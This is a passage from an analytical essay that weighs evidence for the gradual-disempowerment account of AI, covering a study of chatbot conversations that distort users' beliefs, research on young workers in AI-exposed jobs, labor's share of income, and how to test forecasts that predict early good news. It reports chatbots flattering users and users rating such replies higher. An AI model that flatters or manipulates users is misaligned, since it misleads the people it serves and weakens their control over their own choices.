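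These rates are rough. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's in over 95 percent of test cases, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. If, hypothetically, 1 percent of conversations were moderate and Claude wrongly rated one in twenty of those severe, the errors alone would produce a severe rate of 0.05 percent. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. They also studied only one company's chatbot and looked at each conversation separately, so they usually couldn't tell whether a user followed the advice.

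The trend analysis used more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward talking about relationships can't be the whole explanation. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. Better models also make fewer plain mistakes, so fewer users complain about them, and other kinds of conversation make up more of the sample.

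The study provides very little direct evidence about gradual decline because it measures people's control over their own beliefs and choices. By its definition, even a prisoner can be empowered. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't depend on chatbots misleading anyone, so a rate of zero would not have refuted it. A much higher rate would have fitted the ordinary-problems view, since companies can try to make chatbots less flattering. Sharma and colleagues do suggest a connection to gradual decline, which is that people who work with AI may outcompete people who work without it, and if AI has distorted its users' values, important work will drift away from what humans care about. Testing that would require comparing what the two groups produce.

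Another of their results bears more closely on the argument between Davidson and Greenblatt. Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to conversations in general. Davidson's story of decline requires customers to prefer flattering systems to honest ones, and the result supports that slightly, though giving a quick rating is different from deciding who should manage your money. Lower ratings for such conversations would have counted against the story. Ratings were well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, partly because regret was one of the signs.

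Companies could make this worse by training on such ratings. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training, on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common such replies were, so this model neither amplified nor corrected the users' taste for them.

### Young workers

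Claims about jobs have far more data behind them. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues reported that young workers were falling behind in occupations exposed to AI, meaning those whose tasks a language model could do or speed up. Their revision a year later, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month through June 2026.

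They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent by the same measure.

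Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The declines among young workers came mostly from reduced hiring rather than faster departures. They occurred in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, while employment held steady or grew where people use it more as an aid. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose about 6 percent, and about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

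Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller one. They think interest rates and remote work explain the gap poorly, since it kept widening long after rates peaked and affects the young in particular.

The pattern may also be less new than it looks. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) used public data to compare young workers in exposed industries with those in other industries, then subtracted the same comparison for older workers. On this measure, young workers' relative job losses were about 16 percent by the end of 2025, compared with about 15 percent around the 2001 recession and about 18 percent around the 2008–09 recession, both of which came before generative AI chatbots. But older workers in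 exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions and apparently didn't this time, and the recent drop is large for a period without a recession. In a separate household survey, the loss is about 12 percent or about 2 percent, depending on how the researchers weight the data. Meng and Chen conclude that they can neither attribute the decline to AI nor rule AI out.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not spike in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. They studied those months because they thought this might be the first summer in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. Unemployment among these graduates also did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job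 but weren't looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change the conclusion.

Both findings could be right. A graduate who fails to get a programming job may take a different one, which lowers employment in exposed work without raising unemployment. Early adaptation looks like this, although the new job may be worse.

So far, these figures barely help us choose between the accounts. A gap like this one should appear early on whether AI replaces workers or moves them into other jobs. The opposite result would not have been strong evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' account, since they expect wages to rise for some time before they collapse. A gap that spread to experienced workers and kept growing while total employment fell would be much harder to explain as adaptation. Even that would be evidence about income and work, not about whether the unemployed could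 get a government to respond to them.

### A record low for labor's share

American workers received 52.8 percent of the value that businesses produced in the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*). This was the lowest share since the official series began in 1947. The series leaves out part of the economy, so these numbers differ from the 60 percent that Kulveit and colleagues use. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) blamed automation for the decline.

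AI can't explain most of the fall in labor's share of American income. Jayakumar (2026), in *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay*, quotes the economist Loukas Karabarbounis, who found that the share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year. The decline may have quickened since. According to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), the share fell 1.8 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, or about one percentage point, against an average of about 0.4 points a year since 2000. One year is too short to establish much, and the cause is unclear. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) notes that output rose 1.7 percent that quarter while hours worked rose only 0.3 percent, and lists greater efficiency, better use of existing workers and early effects of AI as possible reasons.

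The account's prediction about labor's share concerns the industries that hand the most work to AI, so a national average can't test it either. A lasting recovery in labor's share in those industries would count against the account, and Kulveit and colleagues would find it hard to dismiss, because they themselves suggest tracking the share. But a lasting fall there would fit concentration of power just as well as it fits this account.

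### When good news is part of the forecast

Duvenaud thinks the short run "probably looks really good for the average human". He expects goods and services to become cheaper and better, and politicians with AI advisers to represent voters more effectively, at least at first. In his account, the danger comes later, when the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy becomes scarce. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a political version in which elections continue for decades while representatives approve recommendations from systems that no human can follow. If either account is right, rising incomes and regular elections are not evidence that people are still in control.

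A theory can legitimately predict good news. Bernard Madoff's clients received statements showing steady gains for years before his investment fund collapsed in December 2008, so their satisfaction didn't show whether the fund was honest. But in 2005 the analyst Harry Markopolos pointed out to regulators that Madoff's supposed strategy would have required more stock options than existed. The theory that Madoff was a fraud predicted both happy clients and a discrepancy of this kind, which an honest fund would not show.

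The mechanism behind gradual decline has similar early consequences. AI could make everyone richer while the state comes to need them less. That change should appear first in where the government gets its revenue, and then in how officials treat groups that no longer have leverage over them. If most revenue came to depend on AI and officials still responded to ordinary citizens for decades, the account would be much less credible, even if it had predicted the prosperity well.

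Defenders also have to treat good and bad news consistently. Suppose the decline account and its rival each give an 80 percent chance that wages will rise over the next five years. Whether wages rise or not, the result shouldn't change anyone's mind about which account is right. A defender who excuses rising wages on these grounds can't also count falling wages as confirmation. Falling wages support the decline account only if it makes them more likely than its rival does, say 40 percent against 20. Rising wages are then 60 percent likely under the decline account and 80 percent likely under its rival, so someone who started at even odds should lower their confidence in the decline account to about 43 percent if wages rise.

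The prediction that everything will look fine until late is hard to count evidence against if nobody says what "late" means, because a defender can answer every good result by saying that the decline hasn't reached that stage. A defender could define "late" without naming a year, for example as "once AI does half of all paid work." People could then check at that point whether supervisors still catch planted errors and whether elections still change policy.

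*Policy myopia* comes close to this, because it says the lost power lies somewhere humans can't understand. But a legislature could test that claim without understanding where the power lies, by rejecting one of the recommendations and seeing whether the government did anything differently.
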